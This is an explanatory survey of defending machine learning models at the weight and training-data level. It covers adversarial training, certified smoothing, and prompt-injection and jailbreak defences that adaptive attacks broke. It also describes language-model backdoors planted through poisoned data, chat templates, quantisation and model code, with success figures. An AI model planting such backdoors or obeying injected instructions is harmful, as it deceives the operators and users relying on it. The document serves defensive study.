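# Defending machine learning models at the model level

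## What is the model layer, and how can an attacker reach it?

A machine learning model is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from examples. A training process turns the examples into a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which determine what the program does with any new input. Spam filters, image generators, chatbots and coding assistants all work this way. They have a weakness that ordinary software lacks, because someone can change their behaviour by altering the examples or the weights, without changing any code that a reviewer could read.

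Researchers have studied attacks on such programs since the mid-2000s. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trace the subject to work on spam filters, where slightly rewording a message was enough to get it through. Interest grew sharply after 2014, when a research team showed that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice could make a strong image classifier name the wrong object. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Language models have since widened the problem, because attackers can now write instructions instead of altering pixels, and can tamper with models that many other people will download.

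The model layer consists of the training data, the training procedure, the weights, and the files and memory that hold the weights. Most practical protection lies outside this layer, in filters, monitors and access limits around the model.

### From training data to a working model

Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple, connected units loosely inspired by nerve cells. Each connection has a weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and sends the result onward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image model whose first layers respond to edges and whose deeper layers combine edges into faces.

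Training usually starts from random weights. The training program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the desired one, and computes a loss, which is a single number for how far off the output was. It then works out how the loss would change if each weight changed a little, and moves every weight a small step in the helpful direction:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss for that weight

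A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the public internet. Engineers do not choose the individual weights, and looking at one does not reveal its purpose. A reviewer can read suspicious source code line by line but has no comparable way to read a table of weights.

This opening phase, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of data, so that it follows instructions, refuses harmful requests or does a particular job well. Fine-tuning can change all the weights. A method that needs less computing power trains only an adapter, a small set of added weights (often of a type called LoRA) that changes the model's behaviour and leaves the main weights in place. The developer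 can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at any point.

Engineers often quantise a model before deploying it, storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 30 billion weights takes up 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 15 gigabytes at 4 bits. Rounding changes many of the weights slightly, so the deployed model is not numerically identical to the one tested before quantisation.

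Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and let customers send requests, while others publish the weights. Anyone can download, run and change these open-weight models, and many people do, sharing modified checkpoints and adapters with one another.

### Two places to put a defence

An application-layer defence protects a system without changing the model, for example by filtering inputs and outputs or limiting who may use the model and how often. A model-level defence acts on the training data, the training procedure, the weights, or the files and memory holding them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes much the same distinction between safeguards that developers build into the weights and external ones that monitor a model in use.

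The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sensibly groups monitors that read a model's internal activity while it runs with filters and other deployment-time monitoring, since they do not alter the weights and an operator can switch them off. Tekeste and colleagues divide the field differently. They treat resistance to hostile inputs as a property of the model and safety as a property of the whole system, and they put training on human feedback in the system category beside run-time guardrails. If defences are classified by what they act on, such training is model-level because it changes the weights.

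The difference matters most once an attacker has the weights. A filter is a separate program, so a person who runs the model on their own machine can leave it out. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe disabling such tools as trivial. The developer also cannot monitor how that copy is used, cut off access by banning an account, or withdraw the model if it proves faulty. In April 2025 OpenAI reverted an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues point out that the company could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because it cannot recall the existing copies.

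Theft would put a closed model in the same position. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Whether weights are released or stolen, the only protection that remains is what training has built into them, and that protection is currently weak. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the safeguards in released models as relatively easy to remove.

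Application-layer defences have a different problem when the operator is honest but the model is compromised. The usual worry is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input matches a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger. The trigger might be an odd phrase or something as ordinary as the length of the message. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, which is why ordinary testing can miss them. A filter may catch output that looks wrong, such as abuse or a known attack command, but it is much less likely to catch a coding model that adds one subtly insecure line when the trigger is present, because the result looks like any other code. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026), which plants backdoors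 by editing weights directly, warns that application-layer controls alone may be insufficient against compromise at the weight level.

The outer layer is still useful. A sandbox that stops a coding assistant from reaching the internet limits the damage whether or not the weights are compromised, but the operator cannot use it to find out whether they are.

### One coding model, stage by stage

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight coding model, fine-tunes it on its own code, quantises it to fit cheaper hardware, and lets it run commands in a terminal. People outside the company could have interfered with the model well before the download.

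An attacker can reach the model earliest through its training data. Poisoning means planting harmful examples in that data, and an attacker may need only the ability to publish on the web. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes one route in its taxonomy of attacks. Publishers of some large datasets distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content, so a person who buys lapsed domains on the list controls what later users of the dataset collect from them. Developers also gather instructions and human ratings for fine-tuning from many contributors, any of whom could supply bad examples.

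A model may pass through several intermediaries between the developer and the company. Open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, sometimes across jurisdictions, and Casper and colleagues observe that long supply chains make it easier for a single actor to introduce a backdoor. Someone who can write to a checkpoint could plant one by editing a few neurons, without any training data.

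**Download.** A downloaded model comes as a package that contains more than the weights. Some packages include code that runs when the model loads, so an attacker can hide conventional malware there. Most chat models also come with a chat template, a short script that arranges the operator's instructions and the user's message into the format the model expects. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) showed that a tampered template can insert hidden instructions every time the model is used. The attacker only has to distribute a modified copy of the package, and doesn't need to change the weights. The poisoned templates passed the automated security scans on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models, and got past the injection defences that the researchers tried on two benchmarks for AI agents.

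At this point the company lacks provenance, a verifiable record of where the model came from and how it was changed. Conventional software has standards for cryptographic records that run from build to deployment. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* found no equivalent guarantee for the chat templates of open-weight models. A reference model, a trusted original copy to compare with the suspect checkpoint, would also help, but the company may not have one.

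**Fine-tuning.** The company now exposes its private code to the downloaded package. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) considers a malicious model author who hides logic in the code shipped with the weights. The company controls its training scripts and data, but it must run the supplied code to load the model, and the hidden logic works during ordinary fine-tuning. The attacker later recovers secrets from the private data by querying the finished service. A third-party adapter or a contractor with access to the fine-tuning data would give an attacker another route.

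A backdoor can survive later fine-tuning on clean data. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested this with a backdoor that leaks the operator's confidential instructions when the input reaches a certain length. The researchers planted it using a coding dataset, then fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The backdoor still worked in about 40% of attempts. The model sorted news with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for one that had no backdoor before fine-tuning, so a check of ordinary performance would have raised no suspicion.

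**Quantisation.** *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations* (2026) describes an attacker who publishes a checkpoint or adapter with a backdoor that works only when the input contains a trigger and the model is run in an optimised way. The company inspects the model in its unoptimised form, where even the trigger produces a harmless answer. When the company then switches on a standard optimisation, such as storing weights as 8-bit integers, the same trigger activates the backdoor. The attacker does not need to tamper with the optimisation software or have any access after publishing the model. Testing the model in the form that will go into service could expose the backdoor, but a tester who does not know the trigger may still find nothing.

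**Use.** When a model can use a terminal, anyone who can put text in front of it becomes a possible attacker, including strangers who write web pages, bug reports or files in public code repositories. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, stress that an input that would make a chatbot produce forbidden text can make an agent with a terminal delete a file or send one out. Customers with query access could try to copy the model or extract its training data. Someone with access to the machine could change the model's weights directly. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, treat attacks on the weights of deployed, quantised models as a separate category, with two kinds of defence: making the model tolerate changed weights, and checking a signature to detect the change.

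The defender also has less to work with at each later stage. In the scheme of Wu and colleagues, a defender controls the data and the design of the model before training. After training, the defender may have only a suspect model and perhaps a small set of clean examples. Once the model is answering queries, the defender may have only the inputs. Our company started at the second stage, after training.

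### Attack classes and the access they need

NIST sorts attacks by what the attacker controls: the training data, the model's weights, its source code, the documents it reads, or only the ability to send it queries. The table applies this approach to the attacks that model-level defences must counter.

| Attack class | Access needed | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile inputs | Sending queries, or control of text or images the model will read | Wrong answers, forbidden output, unwanted actions by an agent |
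| Poisoned data | Adding or changing some training examples | Backdoors, errors on chosen subjects, general loss of quality |
| Edited weights | Write access to a checkpoint or adapter before the victim uses it | Backdoors, weakened safeguards |
| Altered files or memory | Changing the code or template in a model package, or writing to the storage or memory of the machine that runs it | Malware, hidden instructions, corrupted behaviour |
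| Retraining for misuse | A copy of the weights, or a service that fine-tunes the model on request | Loss of refusals, new harmful abilities |
| Copying | Many queries, or theft of the weights | Loss of the developer's investment, a copy outside its control |
| Data leakage | Queries, sometimes the weights | Exposure of private training text, or of whose records the training set held |

To use a backdoor, an attacker must plant it and later get the trigger to the model. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks on predictive models, such as classifiers, that require control over both training and test data. Getting the trigger to the model is difficult if the model handles only internal documents, but much easier if it is a coding agent that reads public repositories.

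One class of attack can also make another easier or harder. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, collect evidence that poisoned data can make it much easier to discover whether a given record was in the training set. They also include one result in the other direction, where a backdoor made a model harder to copy. A defence against one class often works poorly against another. Wu and colleagues point out that adversarial training, which trains a model on hostile inputs so that it learns to handle them, works against adversarial examples but may do nothing about a backdoor planted through poisoned data.

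### How researchers judge a defence

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants. A good defence lowers it, but the rate means little unless the number of tries is also given. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time when given 10 attempts. If an attack works with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 50% chance of success in ten tries therefore corresponds to about 7% per try, which would look reassuring by itself. By the same formula, the 40% success rate that remained after fine-tuning in the *MetaBackdoor* experiment becomes 92% over five tries. Real attempts are seldom fully independent, so these figures are rough.

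Detectors should also be judged by their false positive rate, the share of clean models or inputs they wrongly flag. If a scanner with a 1% false positive rate checks 10,000 shared models, 10 of which carry backdoors, it will flag about 100 clean models. Even if it also catches all 10 backdoored ones, about ten in eleven of its alarms will be false. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a detector that labelled four backdoored models as backdoored and a fifth as suspicious, but also labelled all seventeen clean results as suspicious. If "suspicious" counts as an alarm, its false positive rate was 100%, so a company could not use it to decide what to install.

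A defence can also lower the attack success rate by damaging the model. A model that refused every request would have a rate of zero. Researchers therefore also measure how much ordinary ability the model loses, and Tekeste and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy on normal inputs next to accuracy under attack. For open-weight models, researchers also measure tamper resistance, which is how well the safeguards survive when someone changes the weights or internal activity. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make undoing them require a lot of fine-tuning and data.

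All of these numbers depend on how hard the tester tried. A defence that stops last year's attacks may fail against others, so the proper test is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported that stronger adaptive attacks got past published defences against jailbreaks (inputs that make a model break its safety rules) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads). An attack success rate measured only with fixed, older attacks is therefore best read as a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve.

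A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated bound can succeed. For example, no change to an image smaller than a given size will fool the model. Attacks outside the bound may still succeed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that mathematical proofs of a model's safety assume that conditions in use match those in testing, and that researchers cannot yet scale these proofs to large models. For the models most companies download, the evidence that a defence works is still its record against the attacks people have tried.

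## Can a model be trained to resist hostile inputs?

The most widely studied way to harden a model against hostile inputs is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem, and later work has kept the form:

minimise over θ: the average over training examples (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

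Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input such as an image, y for its correct label, and L for the loss. In the bracketed part, the attacker looks for the change δ that increases the loss most without exceeding the limit ε. The defender then chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low. Ordinary training has no attacker, so δ is zero.

The usual testing ground is CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is hard to see. If the worst loss within that limit were low for an image, no permitted attack on it could succeed. But nobody can compute the true worst change for a large network, so trainers approximate it. With the settings that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*,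 used, one training step goes roughly like this:

1. Take a training image and add a small random change within the limit.
2. Work out for each colour value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and move it by 2 in that direction.
3. Pull back any value that has moved more than 8 from the original.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until there have been ten rounds.
5. Adjust the weights so that the loss on the altered image falls.

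They also count the loss on the unaltered image, so that the model doesn't lose too much ordinary accuracy.

Ten steps uphill in loss could easily miss the most damaging change to an image. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The losses it reached clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that a model able to withstand this attack would withstand any other attack that follows the slope of the loss. Their evidence covers only that kind of search, and they acknowledged that isolated, much more damaging changes could still exist. Their best CIFAR-10 model classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks.

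### What robustness costs

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the ten rounds make each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Their best model reached 74% in 2024, after training on 300 million synthetic images with more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. They also fitted curves to many smaller runs to predict how much more computation would help. The curves flatten near 90%, and getting there would take about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time.

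Part of the shortfall comes from the benchmark itself. In a small study with human volunteers, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fitted their original labels. A change of 8 per colour value is sometimes enough that people no longer call a picture of a horse a horse, and a model that agrees with them is marked wrong. A perfect score is therefore out of reach under the present rules, but 74% is still well short of what people manage.

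The record has barely moved since. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, raised it from 73.71% to 75.28% without further training. They took an adversarially trained model and added an operation before each activation function (the fixed function that a unit applies to its sum). When a value is close to its average over the training set, the operation replaces it with that average. They reasoned that small variations around the average carry little information about ordinary images but can be exploited by an attacker. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models from a public leaderboard in July 2026, and the MeanSparse model was still the most robust on CIFAR-10. The figure has risen from 46% to 75% in nine years, on images far simpler than those a self-driving car's camera records.

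The same model gets 93.6% of unaltered images right. The best ordinary model gets 99.5%, so the robust one makes about thirteen times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking it. Bunzel notes that papers on robustness rarely give this comparison. Some of the gap arises because the most accurate ordinary models use different architectures. When he matched each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture, the average gap was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. About half of all his matches are approximate. The most reliable figure is the average gap of 8.5 points on ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs in a thousand classes, because every match there is direct.

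This drawback affects every input, but the benefit comes only on hostile ones. The tradeoff isn't worthwhile for sorting holiday photos, but it may be for detecting malware, where people constantly try to fool the classifier.

### A guarantee made from noise

A better attack could lower the 75% score. Randomised smoothing is a certified defence, so its protection doesn't depend on which attacks people have tried. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, make many copies of an image, add different random noise to each, run the classifier on all of them and return the most common answer. They train the classifier on noisy images because the method only works if it can cope with noise.

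Let σ be the strength of the noise and p the probability that the classifier gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. The vote then cannot change for any alteration smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a bell curve lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so the certified radius R is about 0.64.

The proof considers the worst-case classifier that would still give the winning answer on a share p of the noisy copies. This classifier divides images along a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of the attack. If the attacker moves the image a distance d towards the boundary, the share of winning votes falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x. Any real classifier with the same p does at least as well, whatever its architecture. In the example,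 a move of 0.3 leaves at least 75% of the votes, and a move of 0.64 could bring the share down to half.

The radius is a distance, calculated by scaling the colour values to run from 0 to 1, squaring each change, adding up the squares and taking the square root. A radius of 0.64 covers changing one value by about 160 levels out of 255, a thousand values by about 5 levels each, or every value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 3. The adversarial-training benchmark allows changes of 8 levels per value, which can add up to a distance of 1.74, so this certificate wouldn't cover many of the attacks in that test. It also doesn't cover a slight rotation or shift if the change in pixel values exceeds the radius. The certificate applies to one image at a time and doesn't guarantee that the label is right. If nine noisy copies in ten get the same wrong label, the formula gives that label the same radius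 it would give a correct one.

The defender also has to estimate p by sampling, and a cautious estimate either shrinks the radius or requires many samples. Suppose 90 of 100 noisy copies agree. At the 99.9% confidence that Cohen and colleagues use, this only shows that p is at least about 0.78, and the radius shrinks to 0.38. With 100,000 copies and the same share of votes, the radius recovers to about 0.63, but certifying one ImageNet photograph this way took them 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. Prediction without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. When the vote is close, their method gives no answer, so an attacker can force a refusal by pushing an image towards a tie.

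A larger σ adds more noise, which allows larger certificates but makes images harder to recognise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) measured this effect on CIFAR-10 with a model that removes most of the noise before classifying. Each figure below is the share of images that the system both classified correctly and certified at the given radius.

| Noise σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
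|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 4.9% |

The zeros come from sampling. With 10,000 copies, even a unanimous vote at σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius above about 1.6.

Sun and colleagues use a second model to choose the noise for each image, and they certify that choice too. On ImageNet, this method certified 17% of images at radius 2.0, where a fixed σ of 0.5 certified none. The fixed setting did better at smaller radii, certifying 64.4% at radius 0.5 compared with 60.6% for the flexible method. The flexible method therefore gives up some protection against small changes to gain some against large ones. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% at radius 0.5. Certified accuracy has risen substantially in six years, but each certificate still takes many seconds to compute.

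None of this transfers easily to text, because words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixel values can. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes the standard noise assumptions as ill-defined for tokens. SmoothLLM, an early attempt at a certificate against jailbreaks, randomly changes characters in the prompt and combines the model's responses. Its proof assumes that an attack always fails once at least a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested real attacks and found that their success declines gradually as more characters change, rather than dropping suddenly to zero. It instead assumes only that an attack with that many changed characters fails with at least some stated probability. The resulting guarantee depends on measurements of known attacks, so it offers less protection against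 new ones.

### Hardening language models from the inside

Adversarial training has the same trouble with text, because a jailbreak can be an ordinary paragraph and there is no natural ε for paragraphs. Searching for hostile wording during training is also slow. Latent adversarial training avoids both problems by attacking the model's internal activations, which are numbers that an attack can change slightly in any direction.

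In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) train a model to refuse harmful requests even when an attack alters its internal activity. They pair each request with a harmful answer and a refusal. As the model processes the request, the attack makes a limited change to its internal activity at four layers, chosen to make the harmful answer as likely as possible. They then adjust the weights so that the model refuses despite the change. To keep the model useful, they also train it on harmless conversations or penalize it for drifting from the original model's answers to them.

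They compared the original Llama 3 8B model, a version with extra training to refuse, and a version that was also trained against attacks on its internal activity and on the numerical form of its input. The figures are attack success rates.

| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Request reworded by another language model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
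| Start of the answer supplied by the attacker | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Extra text found by automated search | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

Refusal training alone made the model more vulnerable to rewording. The combined method helped against every attack but used about nine times as much computation as refusal training. On an older Llama model, a rival method that searched for hostile text during training needed more than 700 times as many passes through the network. The combined method slightly reduced the model's score on a broad knowledge test, from 63.8% to 61.3%. The attack success rates may be too high, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that their automatic grader sometimes counted failed attacks as successes. But they may also understate the model's vulnerability, because the attacks were general-purpose and the researchers found prompts by hand that still broke the hardened model.

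Circuit breakers also work on internal activity, but without a simulated attacker inside the model. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful text moves away from the original pattern, which is called rerouting. A second training goal keeps activity on harmless text, and on refusals, close to where it was. A model tricked into starting a harmful answer should then lose the ability to continue it. When the researchers supplied the opening of such an answer, the modified model's activity diverged from the original's. Leaving refusals out of the second goal made the model more resistant but damaged its ordinary abilities.

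The paper reported high robustness even against attackers who could directly adjust the numerical form of the input. Within about a month, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) showed that an existing attack of that kind succeeded every time after a few simple changes. The attack requires a copy of the model, and Schwinn cautioned that the result might not apply to attackers who can only enter text. Neither that test nor the Llama 3 comparison included attackers who retrain the model's weights, who are harder for both methods to resist.

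Prompt injection needs a different defence because the harmful instruction is often for an action that is innocent in itself, such as sending an email. A language model receives the user's instructions and the documents it must process as one stream of tokens, with no reliable way to tell which part to obey. StruQ separates the two with reserved markers and trains the model to ignore instructions in the document part. SecAlign trains the model on documents that contain planted instructions. Each document is paired with two answers, one that does the user's task and one that follows the planted instruction, and the model learns to prefer the first. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained in a similar way, reportedly succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools.

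ASIDE changes the architecture instead. It rotates the list of numbers that represents each document token, so the same word reaches the model in a different form depending on whether it came from the user or a document. Its developers reported that the model separated instructions from data more clearly and resisted injection better, even without special safety training.

### What happened when attackers adapted

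In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tested twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some only add text to the prompt, some put a filter around the model, and some run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Three train the model itself: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign. ASIDE and latent adversarial training were not among the twelve.

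For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work. One kind of attack uses the model's gradients to guide its search. Another trains a second language model to write attacks, rewarding it for success, and a third repeatedly varies the most promising attempts and keeps the best. The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 people. They checked successful attacks by hand to exclude any that had only fooled the automatic grader.

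| Defence | Test | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Harmful requests | 100% success |
| StruQ | Making the model print a chosen phrase | Success in every case tried |
| Meta SecAlign | Hijacking an agent with tools | 96% success, up from the reported 2% |

The Circuit Breakers result settles the doubt that Schwinn left open, because this attack worked through ordinary text. The StruQ result is easier to overrate, because getting a model to print a phrase is very different from getting it to leak a file. The drop in Meta SecAlign's robustness matters most for anyone running an agent. Only the effort put into the attack changed, while the model, defence and benchmark stayed the same. Many successful attacks on the training-based defences imitated messages from the operator, which is nearly the same confusion that StruQ and SecAlign train models to avoid.

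The researchers blame the training method. All three defences prepared their hostile examples from set rules and existing attack techniques, and the models learned to handle those examples without learning to resist attacks in general. Work on image models went through the same stage. Lasting gains came only from computing a new attack against the current weights at every training step, as Mądry and colleagues did, and even those gains cover only the kinds of attack used in training. Latent adversarial training also computes new attacks as it goes, which is a reason to expect more of it. But it attacks the model by changing its internal activations directly, while a real attacker has to find words that produce a similar effect. Only tests with adaptive text attacks can show whether resistance to those internal changes also gives resistance to hostile text.

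Defenders can fairly object that few attackers have a research laboratory's computers or 500 helpers. A defence that stops casual attackers and makes determined ones use more resources has some value, even if it is always broken eventually. *The Attacker Moves Second* is consistent with this view. It assumes an attacker with plenty of computing power and tests whether the defences hold, not how much effort it takes to break them. It also calls filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. But it rejects any comparison with encryption for a defence that a cluster of graphics cards can beat in a day.

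How much the extra effort matters to an attacker depends on where the model runs. One standard automated attack uses 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to find one short piece of hostile text. An online service could notice that and close the account. Someone with a downloaded copy can run the queries unseen, and may be able to reuse the text against other people running the same model. To show that a defence makes attacks harder, a defender would need to report the queries or money required per successful attack, with and without the defence. The human contest suggests that measuring the effort of automated attacks alone is not enough. On a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants between them broke every one.

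The company with the coding agent from the first section is in a weak position because its model is based on one that anyone can download. An attacker can test attacks on the original model before planting text in a code repository that the agent will read. The company's fine-tuning may stop some of these attacks from working, but the attacker can plant many and needs only one to succeed.

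## Can a model be trained safely on data that may be poisoned?

Adversarial training assumes that no one has tampered with the training data. But a large language model learns from text that anyone can publish, so an attacker can try to plant a backdoor by publishing poisoned documents for a developer's web crawler to collect. Researchers used to measure such attacks as a percentage of the training data. Because larger models train on more text, a fixed percentage meant that attackers would have to write more documents to poison them.

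In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the percentage of training data that is poisoned hardly matters. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb for using computing power well. The rest, all in the two smallest sizes, were trained on either half or twice that ratio. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all. The poisoned documents taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

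The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Larger models learn more from each example, and Souly and colleagues suggest that this may offset the poisoned documents' smaller share of the training text.

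The result undermines any defence that depends on an attacker having to control a fixed percentage of the training data. If the attack had needed 0.1% of the largest model's text, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of that length, roughly 600 times as many as it actually took, and the developer could have raised that number by adding clean text. Spot checks don't help much either. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's data held roughly 155 million documents, and a team that read 10,000 of them at random would have had a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Statistical methods that tolerate 1% of bad data, for example, usually guarantee only that the model's average error stays small, and a backdoor can control what the model does after one phrase without changing that average.

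Gibberish is simple to teach, but the pattern also held for two other backdoors. One made a model switch from English to German, and the other made it answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, 50 to 90 poisoned examples raised the attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

Further training on clean data weakened these backdoors, but at very different speeds. During pre-training, the language switch faded slowly over thousands of clean steps. In fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones brought compliance with harmful requests close to zero. The fastest repair needed only about 100 German questions with English answers to cut the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. But it trained directly against the planted behaviour, and a real defender would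 not know what that behaviour was. These results are a reason for developers to use their least trusted data first and finish on data they trust. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a product.

### Searching the data for poison

Developers already discard much web text before training, and ordinary quality filters might have caught many of the gibberish documents. Souly and colleagues added their documents directly to the training data, so their experiment didn't test this. To catch poison that reads like normal text, developers need a filter based on what a model learns from each example.

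Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, does this for classifiers. The developer trains a model on the suspect data, then takes each class in turn:

1. Run every example through the model and record its activations at a late layer as a list of numbers, h.
2. Subtract the class average, h̄, from each list.
3. Find the direction v along which the lists vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared projection on that direction, ((h − h̄) · v)².
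5. Delete the examples with the highest scores and train again on the rest.

Suppose an attacker adds a small pattern to pictures of cats and labels them "ship". The trained model reacts strongly to the pattern, so these pictures should lie apart from the real ships, and the line joining the two groups should be the main direction of variation.

Poisoned examples dominate the variance in a class only if there are enough of them. If they make up a small share ε of the class and lie a distance d from the other examples, they add about εd² to the variance along the line between the two groups. This exceeds the largest natural variance, s², only when d is greater than about s/√ε. When 5% of a class is poisoned, d must be about 4.5 times s. For 250 poisoned documents among 155 million, it must be almost 790 times s. Even if the developer narrowed the search to a million documents that included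 all 250, d would have to be about 63 times s. The main directions of variation in web text are far more likely to reflect language, subject or format than poisoning.

Activation clustering compresses the same activations to a few dimensions and splits each class into two groups. It assumes that mislabelled cats and real ships get the label "ship" for different reasons and so form separate clusters. An unusually small or distinct cluster is suspect. But the algorithm returns two groups even when the data is clean, so a class that naturally contains sailing boats and oil tankers can look poisoned. Web text has no labelled classes, and it has thousands of natural clusters. Both methods also need a model that has already learned from the poisoned data, which for pre-training means an extra training run before cleaning can begin.

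Searching for poison is more promising in fine-tuning datasets, because they are smaller and often labelled. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, fine-tuned two models to sort security alerts. They added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all labelled benign, to 1,000 correctly labelled ones. Both models then dismissed every malicious alert from Alice in the test. Anyone with the dataset could have found the problem by counting labels per user.

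The experiment is weak evidence for a targeted backdoor, though. One of the models scored 17.3% on ordinary alerts before fine-tuning and 82.7% after poisoning. The two scores add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the model had switched from calling every alert malicious to calling every alert benign.

### Training separate models and letting them vote

Partition certificates avoid the search. A fixed rule assigns each document to one of, say, 250 parts, usually by computing a hash (a number derived from the document's content). The developer trains one model on each part, and the 250 models vote on every answer.

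Suppose they vote 180 to 70. A planted document lands in one part and reaches one model, so at worst it switches one vote. Each switch takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two:

documents needed to overturn the vote ≥ (180 − 70) / 2 = 55

An attacker needs at least 55 planted documents to tie the vote at 125 each, so no set of 54 can change this answer, whatever the documents contain. Editing an existing document can count as two changes, because it removes the old text from one part of the training data and may add the new text to another.

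The published attack used 250 poisoned documents, so this certificate doesn't cover it. To certify an answer against that many, the developer would need about 1,140 models with the same 72% majority, or 501 even if the vote were unanimous.

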